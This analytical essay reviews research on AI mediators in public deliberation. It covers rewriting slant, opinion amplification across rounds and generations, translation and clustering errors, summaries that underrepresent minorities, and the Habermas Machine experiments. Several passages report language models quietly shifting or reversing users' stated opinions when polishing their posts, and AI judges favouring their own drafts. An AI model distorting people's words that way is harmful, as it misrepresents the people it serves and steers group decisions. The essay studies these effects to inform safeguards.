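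This advice is useful to anyone who counts predicted rankings, as the Habermas Machine's simulated election does. But the proof assumes that errors scatter around each person's true ranking, so the Borda count does not protect against errors that mostly point the same way. The organisers could check for such a bias by asking 50 of the 300 people to cast real votes and comparing these with the predictions, though it might be simpler to let everybody vote.

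### When a model polishes what people write

Even the strict form of the restriction allows the model to help people express themselves. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how faithfully language models do this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families human-written tweets and arguments on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to improve the tweets or turn the arguments into posts while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

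A set of five text classifiers measured the slant by scoring every original and rewritten version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For example, one tweet about feminism went from 0.70 to 0.97 after Llama rewrote it. The main analysis left out rewrites that took the opposite side, since few users would post something that contradicted their view. Even so, Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted opinions on all six Twitter topics. It moved them in favour of feminism, abortion and action on climate change, and against atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though on a few topics the shift wasn't statistically significant.

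That analysis is more relevant to a consultation. A participant who must approve the edited text will probably notice if it reverses her opinion, but she may well accept a version slightly firmer than what she wrote, particularly if it is better written.

Reversals were common too, and they mostly followed the direction of the slant. These are the percentages of texts that ended up on the other side, as Tsirtsis and colleagues measured them for Gemma and for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model of the nine:

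| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | gpt-5.6-luna: against to in favour | gpt-5.6-luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of the reversals come from missed sarcasm. One tweet mocked the alarm over melting summer ice and carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, but the rewrite was a sincere appeal for climate action. Gemma made tweets more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the slant isn't simply left-wing. Part of it may just be a tendency to write positively.

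No human readers checked the scores, which is the study's main weakness. The classifiers agreed with human labels about 87% of the time on the tweets and 90% on the arguments, but only 82% on feminism, where the reversals were most frequent. They may also score polished text differently from rough text. However, the slant moved in the expected direction when the researchers told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views, which supports the measure. On abortion, the slant weakened and even reversed as the instruction became more conservative.

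A model's stated opinions only moderately predict the slant in its edits. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed positive opinions but edited posts against it. Organisers therefore need to test the model on the editing task itself.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also traced one slant to a single line of instructions. On the social network X, users can press a button to have the chatbot Grok explain a post. The researchers ran the button's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each, and had another model classify the 1,170 resulting claims. When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When it was pro-life, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they removed a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives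 if necessary. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, so the result is weak evidence about Grok in general. But it shows that whoever writes a facilitator's instructions can create a slant with one reasonable-sounding sentence, perhaps by accident.

### From one edit to a group's opinion

A small slant in each of the AI's edits can grow in a deliberation, because people read one another's messages, change their minds and write again, and the AI edits the new messages too. The slant would stay small if people wrote only to the organisers. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted Friedkin and Johnsen's standard model of social influence to deliberations of this kind.

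Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of her own initial opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions she reads from others, with weight 1 − λ. A high λ means that she is stubborn. The AI stands in between, so when somebody holds opinion x, the others read

mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the AI's neutral point, the only opinion it passes on unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit. The AI has the same effect as an extra neighbour who talks to everybody and never changes her mind.

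Suppose everyone gives everyone else equal weight, the average opinion starts at 0.5, the neutral point is 0.7 and m is 0.9. One edit turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a shift of 0.02 that hardly anyone would notice. If people give their initial view a weight of only 0.1, the average opinion x stops moving when

x = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9x + 0.07)

which gives x ≈ 0.595. The shift is now about 0.095, nearly five times the effect of one edit. If people give their initial view a weight of 0.5, the same calculation gives a shift of about 0.018, slightly less than a single edit. In general, the final shift is the shift from one edit multiplied by

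(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With m at 0.9, this factor is above 1 whenever λ is below about 0.47, so the group amplifies the slant unless people give their own starting point nearly half the weight. This is awkward for supporters of deliberation, who want people to listen to each other and be willing to change their minds.

But the shift takes many rounds to reach its final value. With λ at 0.1, it is 0.018 after one round and 0.044 after three, so perhaps half of the full effect would appear in a weekend meeting, and nearly all of it in a permanent online forum.

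Tsirtsis and colleagues then replaced the simple formula with the distortions they had measured in Gemma, and ran the model on real follower networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. The shift was largest when people weren't stubborn and the two sides were almost equal in size. The opinions were simulated, and nobody has yet measured this amplification among people.

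One countermeasure that follows fairly directly from the model is to show participants each other's original words next to the edited version. Some would then rely on the original, so less of the slant would pass from person to person. Having the writer alone approve the edits doesn't have this effect, because readers still see only the edited text.

### The next model, and the one after it

In that model, the AI stays the same, but circularity adds a slower loop from one generation of AI models to the next. The earlier example, in which the rule settled at about 5.7 instead of 5, is one case of a simple formula. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

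Let h be the view that people would reach independently, k the mediator's share of the result, and b the slant that the rest of its training adds in each round. If the current rule is v, the next mediator leans towards v + b, and the next rule is

(1 − k)h + k(v + b)

The rule stops changing when it equals v, which happens at

v* = h + kb/(1 − k)

On a scale from 0 to 100, with b = 5, the rule drifts away from what people want as follows:

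| Mediator's share of the result (k) | Drift after one process | After five | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 13.4 | 20 |

After a single process, a mediator with a share of 0.8 has moved the rule eight times as far as one with a share of 0.1. In the long run it moves the rule 36 times as far, so a trial that compared the two over one process would badly underestimate the difference. The mediator's share also matters more than its slant, because doubling the slant b doubles the long-run drift, while raising the share k from 0.5 to 0.8 quadruples it. If k reached 1, people would have no influence and the rule would move by 5 points in every generation.

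Research on retraining gives some support to the idea of a threshold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review a proof that a generative model repeatedly trained on its own output stabilizes if that output is a small enough share of the training data. Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though. In experiments on three tasks, *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (2026) found that retraining on data the model had influenced increased "preference bias" and decreased "disparate bias". Filtering the training data with a reward score reduced the problem.

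The formula's largest omission is that it holds h, people's independent view, fixed. People who live with a chatbot for a year may come to think that its rule is normal. Suppose their independent view moves a tenth of the way towards the current rule in each generation. With k = 0.5 and b = 5, the rule then stays about 4 points above what people want, and both rise by about 0.4 points per generation until the rule reaches the end of the scale. People surveyed after ten generations would be fairly content with a rule that their predecessors would have rejected.

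Qiu and colleagues, whose threshold for false beliefs depends on how much people and the AI trust each other, also simulated such a loop with language models. A hundred copies of a small GPT model played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. They consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On one question, about the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the group began in two camps but held closely similar views after 200 rounds. Language models imitating people may change their views more easily than people do, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not show how strong it is.

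The authority in that simulation had no built-in opinion to promote. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, prove something similar for a platform that predicts each person's opinion, uses the prediction to influence them, and retrains on what people say afterwards. The more susceptible people are to the predictions, the less their opinions differ in the end. In the limit everybody agrees, even if they all resist one another's influence. Among the 300, a mediator with b = 0 could therefore still erase the view of the 30.

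The loop can also favour some people over others. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI that combines the beliefs of a network's members, feeds the result back to them, and can rely on some members more than others. A mediator that had learned mostly from fluent writers would present their views to everyone else as the view of the group.

Agenda power also arises in the training of models. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which a model's owner filters its outputs, trains the next model on those that remain, and lets the public choose which of the new outputs to keep and share. If the owner's and the public's favourites overlap, only the overlap survives. Otherwise, the owner determines the range and the public chooses within it. For example, if the owner is equally happy with any rule from 6 to 8 and the public wants a 5,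 the process ends at 6.

The public has less recourse here than Romer and Rosenthal's voters, because it cannot restore an option the owner has filtered out. The result relies on strong assumptions, including that preferences never change and that filtered AI output eventually swamps the original data. The second assumption would not hold for a developer that kept drawing on fresh human opinions.

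### Comparing the tasks

The models suggest three criteria for judging each task. Discretion is how much the output can vary while still looking like a reasonable response to the input. Visibility is how easily someone who could correct an error will notice it. Repetition is how often the same slant enters the result, within one process or across several.

| Task | Discretion | Visibility of errors | Repetition |
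|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | Small, because the original limits the choices | Low for people who read one language, high for bilingual checkers | Every foreign-language text |
| Clarifying and rewording | Moderate, mostly in tone and firmness | High for reversals, low for small shifts | Every message, and again as people respond to one another |
| Clustering | Moderate, in the number and names of the groups | High if the organisers publish the votes and the method | Usually once or a few times |
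| Summarising | Moderate to large, depending on how much it interprets | Fairly high if each point links to its source | After each round of discussion |
| Drafting | Large, especially with a bad fallback and no amendments | High for what the text contains, low for missing options | Every draft, and more if the AI drafts at several levels |
| Judging | Large when the vote is close | Very low if nobody casts a real vote | One choice, but a lean can affect every predicted vote |

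Drafting allows the largest single shift. In the example, a take-it-or-leave-it text could move the rule by almost 3 points on the 10-point scale. One edit moved an opinion by the equivalent of 0.2 points, and a long discussion among easily influenced people moved it by a little under 1. The simple remedy for drafting is free amendment, which in theory brings the result back to 5, and for judging it is to hold the vote. Rewording has no such remedy because its effect is spread over hundreds of messages that each look acceptable.

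A ban on drafting and judging would therefore remove the tasks that involve the most discretion but still allow polishing contributions, one of the most repetitive. A developer that adopted the ban but had its model polish every contribution might gain less than it expected. Asking people questions and leaving their wording alone would be safer, although the choice of questions can also be biased.

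These comparisons leave out the good a mediator might do. The agenda-setter model treats any departure from the median as a loss to the median voter, yet a well-drafted version of the 30's conditional rule might suit both camps better than a 5. In the opinion models, people average numbers and never hear an argument, so a participant who moves from 3 to 5 because she learned of a dangerous combination of medicines looks the same as one who was steered there.

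People may also react to the AI in ways the formulas leave out. They might distrust any text they know a model helped write, or exaggerate their opinions because they expect the AI to tone them down. Nobody has measured k for a real value-setting process. The slant b will differ from topic to topic, and it could change direction between model generations, in which case much of the drift would cancel out.

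Organisers could try to cause such cancelling deliberately by using mediators from several companies. This would work only if the models leaned in different directions, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families mostly lean the same way, possibly because they were trained on much the same internet data.

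## Tests of models on translating, grouping, summarising and ranking

Formulas like these assume a value for a model's slant or error rate. Researchers measure slant and error by comparing a model's output with the texts or votes it worked from, or by asking people what they think of the output. Most of these tests use parliamentary speeches, film subtitles or opinions on subjects like tariffs, and few involve rules for chatbots. Several use models that are small or old by current standards.

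### What survives translation

Models usually preserve a plain "no" when they translate. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) had models translate 216 test items into three languages each, and another model checked whether negative sentences had stayed negative. The models preserved negation accurately, though slightly less well than they preserved positive sentences. Older systems made cruder mistakes. *XNLIeu* (2024), which describes a Basque dataset, gives the example of "No, I live off campus", translated into Basque as "I don't live off campus".

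Tone is harder to translate than literal meaning. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested ten translation setups on 5,624 scenarios from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each scenario, a model wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no requirements covering literal meaning, tone and intent, and social fit, such as the right level of politeness. All ten setups did best on literal meaning, worse on tone and intent, and worst on social fit. Google Translate's Korean version of an Indonesian sentence about the past being unchangeable was so cold that it met only 2 of its 23 requirements. The same translation scored in the top quarter on a standard automatic quality metric.

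In a consultation, people often show how strongly they hold an opinion through their tone. Someone who disagrees politely in Korean could seem almost neutral when translated into English. Better instructions helped on the harder scenarios, where the share of requirements met rose from 36% with a bare instruction to 51% when the model also received the context, a structured brief and some cultural background.

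Models are much worse at translating languages with little training data. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English, then had a model score how much of the meaning survived. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model they tested, preserved the meaning acceptably in 97% of texts on chains of widely used languages. On two chains that included languages such as Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani, it did so in 59% of texts, and the next best model in only 32%.

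Each chain involves five translations, so these figures overstate the damage from a single translation. If every step were equally reliable, 59% over five steps would mean about 90% per step, and 32% would mean about 80%. But the losses probably come mostly from the languages the models translate worst. Most people who answer a consultation write informally, and informal texts also did badly. Averaged over all models and chains, 31% of them passed, compared with 62% of the texts that tested basic meaning.

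### Whose politics translates well

The two camps among the 300 would also want to know that the model translates both camps equally well. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) tested five models on translating European Parliament speeches in all 420 directions between 21 languages. The study ranked eight political groups by translation quality in each direction and combined the rankings with a Borda count, on which equal treatment would give every group an average of 3.5 points out of 7. The large centre-right, socialist and liberal groups averaged between 4.4 and 6.7, depending on the model and the metric. The far-left group never averaged above 1.5, and members without a group did little better.

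The differences behind these rankings were modest. On a 0-to-100 scale of word overlap with the official translation, Llama 3.1 70B's translations into English averaged 41.6 for the socialists and 39.8 for the far left. Part of the gap may come from the topics each group talks about, but it is troubling because the same groups scored high and low with every model.

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, examined whether the cause was how predictable a party's language is to a model. Across 37 languages, models assigned lower probability to texts from far-right and nationalist parties than to texts from social-democratic ones, and they tended to translate a party's texts worse when those texts were less predictable. The pattern was almost identical before and after developers trained the models to follow instructions, so it seems to come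 from the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, and later adjustments would do little to remove it. The 30 people with a conditional rule aren't a party, but a position that few people have written about could be at the same disadvantage.

Some evidence points the other way. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models official and machine-translated versions of a political questionnaire in Spanish and French. The models' average answers to the 62 questions correlated at about 0.95 between the official and machine-translated versions. This suggests that machine translation preserved the broad political content, although the results for individual models sometimes shifted.

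Other problems don't show up as errors. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025) found that machine translation narrows the vocabulary by choosing the most common equivalent, while human translators widen it somewhat. Sometimes a word has no equivalent. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, gives the example of *demokaraasi*, which for Wolof speakers in Senegal has more to do with solidarity and collective security than with choosing between candidates. The obvious translation, "democracy", would mislead an English reader.

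The wording of the request matters too, as it did with Grok's instructions. *We're Cooked!* (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into a language identified only by a charged term such as "enemy" or "neighbour". The models generally didn't ask which language the user meant. They decided for themselves, often without telling the user that they had made a political judgment. No sensible organiser would write such a request, but the test shows that changing one word can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

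### Why one language isn't enough to catch the error

Someone who reads only one language can't check a translation against the original, and a wrong translation may still read well. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) found many such mistakes in English versions of Arabic tweets about mental health, where fluent sentences dangerously changed the author's meaning. Around a third of the critical errors came from dialect.

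*Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues, 2025) covers 14 machine-translated meetings, each between two people. Two annotators marked 222 misunderstandings, some of them twice because both had read most of the meetings. They attributed 36.5% to translation errors and the rest to delays, technical faults and ordinary confusion. In 43% of cases, the speakers showed no sign of having noticed the misunderstanding. The sample is small and the translation system is old. But these speakers could at least notice when an answer made no sense and ask about it, whereas someone who reads 300 written statements usually can't ask.

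One practical check is to translate each contribution back into its writer's language, so she can judge whether it still says what she meant. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation can hide errors of formality or nuance. But when they tested for this, current models mostly reproduced awkward phrasing instead of tidying it up, so the check has some value.

The organisers of an Israeli–Palestinian dialogue, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), took a simpler precaution. They told participants that they were using Google Translate and asked them to write clearly and concisely. This probably prevents some errors, but it also means asking people to give up nuance that the translation might have preserved.

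### From a table of votes to groups of people

Polis (also written Pol.is) avoids interpreting language when it forms groups, because it looks only at votes. Its method, as *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) and Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, describe it, goes roughly like this:

1. The organiser writes some short statements and participants add more. People vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on the statements they see.
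2. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement.
3. It compresses the table into two dimensions that keep as much of the variation between people as possible. Each person becomes a point on a map, close to those who voted like her.
4. It forms up to 100 small clusters of neighbouring points and then combines these into two, three, four or five groups. To do so, it assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
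5. It picks the number of groups that separates people best, with some smoothing so that the number doesn't jump around as votes come in.

Here is a small example, in which 1 means "agree", −1 means "disagree" and 0 means "pass":

| | Adults can judge for themselves | The chatbot can't know who is asking | Answer if only the asker is at risk | Refuse if others could get hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
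| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cem | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dora | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Finn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ana and Ben are lenient, Cem and Dora are strict, and Eva and Finn want a conditional rule. The silhouette score, the usual measure of how separate groups are, compares each person's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. It is 1 when the groups are perfectly distinct. Calculated directly from this table, the score is 0.50 for two groups, 0.67 for three, 0.50 for four and 0.33 for five, so three groups fit best.

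Polis would still report two groups, because it limits the number of groups in very small conversations. Eva and Finn are exactly as far from the lenient pair as from the strict pair, so the software's starting point would determine which pair they are grouped with.

The same thing can happen at a larger scale. Suppose the 140, the 130 and the 30 vote in these patterns and the software settles on two groups. The slightly better fit puts the 30 with the smaller, strict camp, because they distort a small group less than a large one. The report would then show a strict majority of 160 to 140. From a different starting point, the software could put the 30 with the lenient camp and show a lenient majority of 170 to 130, even though nobody's vote had changed.

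### How firm the groups are

Gelauff collected the voting records of 119 Polis conversations. Of the 114 with a reported number of groups, 85 had two, the smallest number the software can select. Each time Polis updates its groups, it starts from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. Gelauff doesn't claim the new numbers are more correct.

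The groups were impossible to reproduce from the exported data, partly because the export contains only the final state. Publishing the code is therefore not enough to let others check the groups Polis produced. Organisers also have to keep a record of what the software does as it runs, or do their own analysis once voting ends.

The table is also mostly empty. In conversations that kept accepting new statements, the typical participant voted on 15% of the statements available to her in her first session. Polis chooses which statements she sees, and its formula favours those that people agree with. A statement that all ten of its voters supported should have had 121 times the weight of an equally divisive one that all ten rejected, but a bug disabled this weighting from March 2025 to July 2026. A mediator can thus influence the groups through the statements it shows, before it groups anyone.

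Some groupings are much more stable, though even a very stable grouping can be one of several reasonable choices. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) sorted responses to a budget consultation in Austin, Texas, into three groups. When the researchers resampled the data and grouped it again, 97–99% of responses kept their label. They had also tried two and four groups, and chose three because it gave the clearest picture.

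### Grouping what people write

Free text has no votes to compare, so the software needs another measure of similarity. One method turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then looks for clusters, much as Polis does with votes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used 384 numbers per text to sort 1,000 answers about how AI had changed people's lives into eight topics. Alternatively, a language model can read a batch of texts, propose a list of themes and assign every text to one of them. The groups then depend heavily on the prompt. A prompt to group texts by the reasons they give would sort the same texts differently from a prompt to group them by the positions they take.

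The choice of model also affects the results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) studied how contested political terms change the stance of models' answers, using another model to classify that stance. The share of answer pairs classified as switching sides ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on which model did the classifying. The texts were AI-written answers on political issues, but sorting people's comments into "lenient" and "strict" is a similar task.

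The software's groups may not match people's own sense of where they stand. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and separately used software to pick out the most unusual texts. The people who said their opinion differed and the people whose texts the software picked overlapped by less than 10%. For example, the software picked someone who used AI for help with fermenting kombucha but didn't feel like a minority at all. It missed someone who did feel like one but had written, much as many others had, that the effects of tariffs were uncertain and more data was needed.

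Both are fair definitions of a minority, but organisers who rely on software to find neglected opinions will mostly find people who don't feel neglected.

### DeliberationBank and the minority gap

The same study is the most thorough test of AI summaries of public opinion so far. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, covers ten questions, on subjects from tipping to refugee policy, each answered by 300 people in the United States. Five models summarised these 3,000 opinions in various batches, producing 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on criteria including representativeness, or how far it reflected their perspective.

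The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion. They then used it to score summaries from 18 models.

To find minority opinions, the software selected texts that were unusual compared with others on the same side or topic. Across the ten questions, these scored an average of 0.0364 lower on representativeness than the other opinions. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the difference was 0.0011. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, so it is clearly not due to chance, and switching to another of these models wouldn't remove it.

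One step on the 1-to-5 scale corresponds to 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the gap of 0.0364 is about 0.3 of a step, which is too small to notice in a single rating. However, the best and worst of the 18 models differ by only 0.05 to 0.1 on representativeness, so holding an unusual opinion reduces how well a summary represents a person by roughly half as much as using the worst summariser instead of the best. On tariffs, the gap reached 0.08, or about two thirds of a step, for people who described themselves as a minority.

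An average loss of 0.3 of a step across the 30 could mean that each of them lost 0.3 of a step, so the summary was slightly worse for everyone. It could also mean that the summary left out three people, who lost three steps each, while the rest lost nothing.

The measure has a further limit for the 30, because the software calculated how unusual a text was by comparing it with its 20 nearest neighbours. If all 30 wrote much the same thing, each would have 29 close neighbours and none would look unusual. The gap of 0.0364 is therefore better evidence about isolated opinions than about a coherent minority of 10%. Some of the gap may also be harmless, since a one-page summary should perhaps leave out details like the kombucha. Some may come from the scoring model, which could underrate how well a summary matches a text unlike those in its training data.

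The order of the opinions made no consistent difference, although the study's introduction lists order bias among the weaknesses it found. In the appendix, where two models summarised 500 or 1,000 comments, opinions near the start of the list did no better or worse than those near the end. The number of opinions mattered more. Scores rose until a summary covered about 100 opinions and then levelled off, so a model that reads all 300 at once may not represent them any better than it would represent 100.

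### Judging on somebody else's behalf

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also tested judging. It gave general-purpose models each annotator's written opinion and asked them to rate the summary as that annotator would. The correlation with the annotators' actual ratings never exceeded 0.4. On representativeness, the better models reached 0.30 to 0.35.

If a model's ratings have a 0.35 correlation with people's own, and both follow a bell curve, then given two people who each rated a summary, the model would correctly tell which gave the higher rating about 61% of the time. The specially trained model reached an average correlation of 0.48 across all the qualities that people rated, which corresponds to about 66%. The earlier examples of predicted votes assumed 75% or 90%.

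This comparison is a little unfair to the models. Each annotator rated a given summary once, and people aren't perfectly consistent, so even an ideal judge's correlation would be well below 1. The general-purpose models also date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody had trained them for the task in the way that Google DeepMind trained the reward model in the Habermas Machine. However, the models' correlations were lower overall when the annotators compared pairs of summaries, which is closer to choosing between drafts.

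Models may do better at predicting whole groups, but high scores can be misleading. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of demographic groups, including their country, age and education, and had them predict the groups' answers to four survey questions. The median score for closeness to the real answers was about 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The median score for capturing which groups resemble each other and which differ was only about 0.06.

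A model can score well on closeness by giving every group nearly the same typical answer. That might be enough to predict a total, but it is much less useful for finding a rule that two opposed camps could both accept, because this requires knowing who disagrees with whom. In a consultation, the model would at least have each person's own words, which these models did not have.

Haznitrama and Oh, reviewing earlier research, report that AI judges also favour texts that appear in certain positions in the list, that they wrote themselves, that are longer, or that sound more confident. Organisers can deal with the position bias by running every comparison in both orders and discarding verdicts that change with the order.

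A model's bias toward its own writing is harder to remove and is a serious problem here. If a model writes one draft and a copy of that model judges it against two drafts from a committee of participants, the committee's drafts start at a disadvantage. Using another company's model as the judge might reduce this bias, but that model could still favour long, confident texts and rank a confident draft that few people want above a hesitant but accurate one.

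This also weakens some of the evidence on translation, since AI judges produced most of it. In Haznitrama and Oh's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists, did the main judging and was one of the ten translators, so its own score deserves some suspicion. The finding that scores fell from literal meaning to tone to social fit is more reliable, because it appeared in all ten setups and the researchers checked the judging against human annotations.

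### Losses that fall on the same people

These results use different measures, so they can't show that summarising is safer than grouping. The 97% for translation is the share of texts that passed a quality threshold, the 42 of 112 is the proportion of conversations in which the number of groups changed, the 0.0364 is a difference between predicted ratings, and the 0.35 is a correlation. The tests also rarely include a human doing the same job, and a tired volunteer summarising 300 opinions might neglect the unusual ones by more than 0.0364.

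The standards of correctness also differ. A translation should be faithful to the original, and a judge's prediction should match a person's real preference, which only that person may know. Grouping has no such standard, so a test can measure whether a grouping is stable and whether outsiders can reproduce it, but not whether it is right.

The results can be compared by who loses out. Translation was worse for political outsiders and for speakers of less common languages. Polis usually reported two groups, which leaves little room for a third position. Summaries represented unusual opinions less well. Even small effects can matter, because the same contribution may pass through all three tasks. As a hypothetical example, if each task lost 10% of the unusual contributions and 5% of the common ones, 73% of the unusual and 86% of the common would remain after all three. The strict form of the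 restriction allows translating, grouping and many summaries, so it wouldn't prevent these losses.

Judging does look the weakest in these tests, at least when a general-purpose model has to stand in for an individual.

All of these tests end with the model's output, so they can't show whether a fault changes what people decide. The speakers in the translated meetings apparently noticed more than half of their misunderstandings and could try to clear them up. A summary that leaves out the 30 does no harm if one of them speaks up and the others listen, but a chart of two camps might persuade that person that speaking up is pointless. Even a poor translation would probably not change the result of a vote that stands at 250 to 50. To find out which faults matter, researchers have to let groups reach decisions with and without the AI's help.

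## Experiments in which the AI drafts or ranks group statements

Google DeepMind ran the founding experiment of this kind in 2023, with participants in the United Kingdom. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Science, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine on small groups trying to agree about questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Their experiments involved 5,734 people.

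The groups usually had five members, who never spoke or wrote to one another. Each member first wrote a private paragraph, averaging about 65 words. The machine used these paragraphs to write several group statements, which the participants rated and ranked. They then criticised the winning statement in private, the machine wrote new versions in response, and the group ranked those too. Finally, each person chose between the winning first version and the winning revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

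### Two models and a simulated election

The machine both drafts and judges, with a separate model for each task. Both are retrained versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The drafter, which has 70 billion parameters, writes 16 candidate statements. The judge, with only 1.4 billion, estimates how much each participant would agree with each candidate, given what she wrote. It learned to do this from earlier participants' rankings, using a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the judge gives two candidates the scores s₁ and s₂ for a particular person, the chance that she prefers the first is

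e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

so a lead of 1 means a chance of about 73%.

The scores give each person a predicted ranking of the statements, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the rankings. It compares the statements in pairs and, if the majorities form a cycle, overrides the narrowest one. Suppose that among nine people, seven prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. Each statement loses to another, but A wins because the method overrides the five-to-four majority that prefers C to A.

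Under this rule, near-copies of a statement don't split the vote, which is useful when one model writes all 16 statements. But the rule follows pairwise majorities, so Kahng and colleagues' guarantee against prediction errors doesn't apply to it.

Participants never saw the 15 losing candidates. Every statement they ranked had already won a simulated election, so the real vote came second.

### The comparison with human mediators

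Tessler, Bakker and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each one the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The estimate from a statistical model was 57.5%, with a range of 53.5% to 61.4%.

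The human mediators were ordinary participants, though, and a professional might have done better. Their texts never went through a round of criticism. Each mediator wrote one text per question, while the machine selected from 16. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

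Another 155 people, who weren't members of the groups, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human ones. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The article's opening summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The closest evidence for this is that the raters thought the human texts were more likely to express the writer's own opinion. For the 30 people with a conditional rule, the inclusion of minority views matters most, and the machine had no clear lead over amateurs on that measure.

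The machine's lead in popularity was also small enough that a vote among human drafts might close it. If how much people like a text follows a bell curve, a 57.5% preference means that the machine's texts scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher on average. Having a group of five vote for the best of three independent human drafts would raise its members' average score by about 0.38 standard deviations if their tastes were unrelated. The gain would be larger if their tastes were similar and smaller if they were opposed, as in two hostile camps.

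On this rough calculation, the strict form of the restriction, in which a committee writes two or three versions and everybody votes, might produce statements as popular as the AI's. But one committee's drafts could be too similar for the vote to help much. The AI's speed is harder to match, since the human mediators needed several minutes for each text and the AI needed seconds.

### Criticism, revision and changed minds

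Across three cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the first version 64% to 68% of the time. People may value a text more simply because they worked on it, so the researchers showed another 50 groups revisions by a machine that had read their criticisms and by one that hadn't, and the groups ranked the revisions informed by their criticisms higher. This is good evidence for the looser form of the restriction, since it shows that people's corrections can improve an AI's draft.

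Revising the statements in response to criticism also gave minority opinions more weight. By the researchers' measure, that weight was 0.29 in the first versions, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. With a majority at 3 and a minority at 7 on the refusal scale, this increase would move the rule from about 4.2 to 4.4. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues see the extra weight as protection against a tyranny of the majority. But it was a by-product of how the machine handled criticism, and in a value-setting process the organisers should decide on any extra weight openly.

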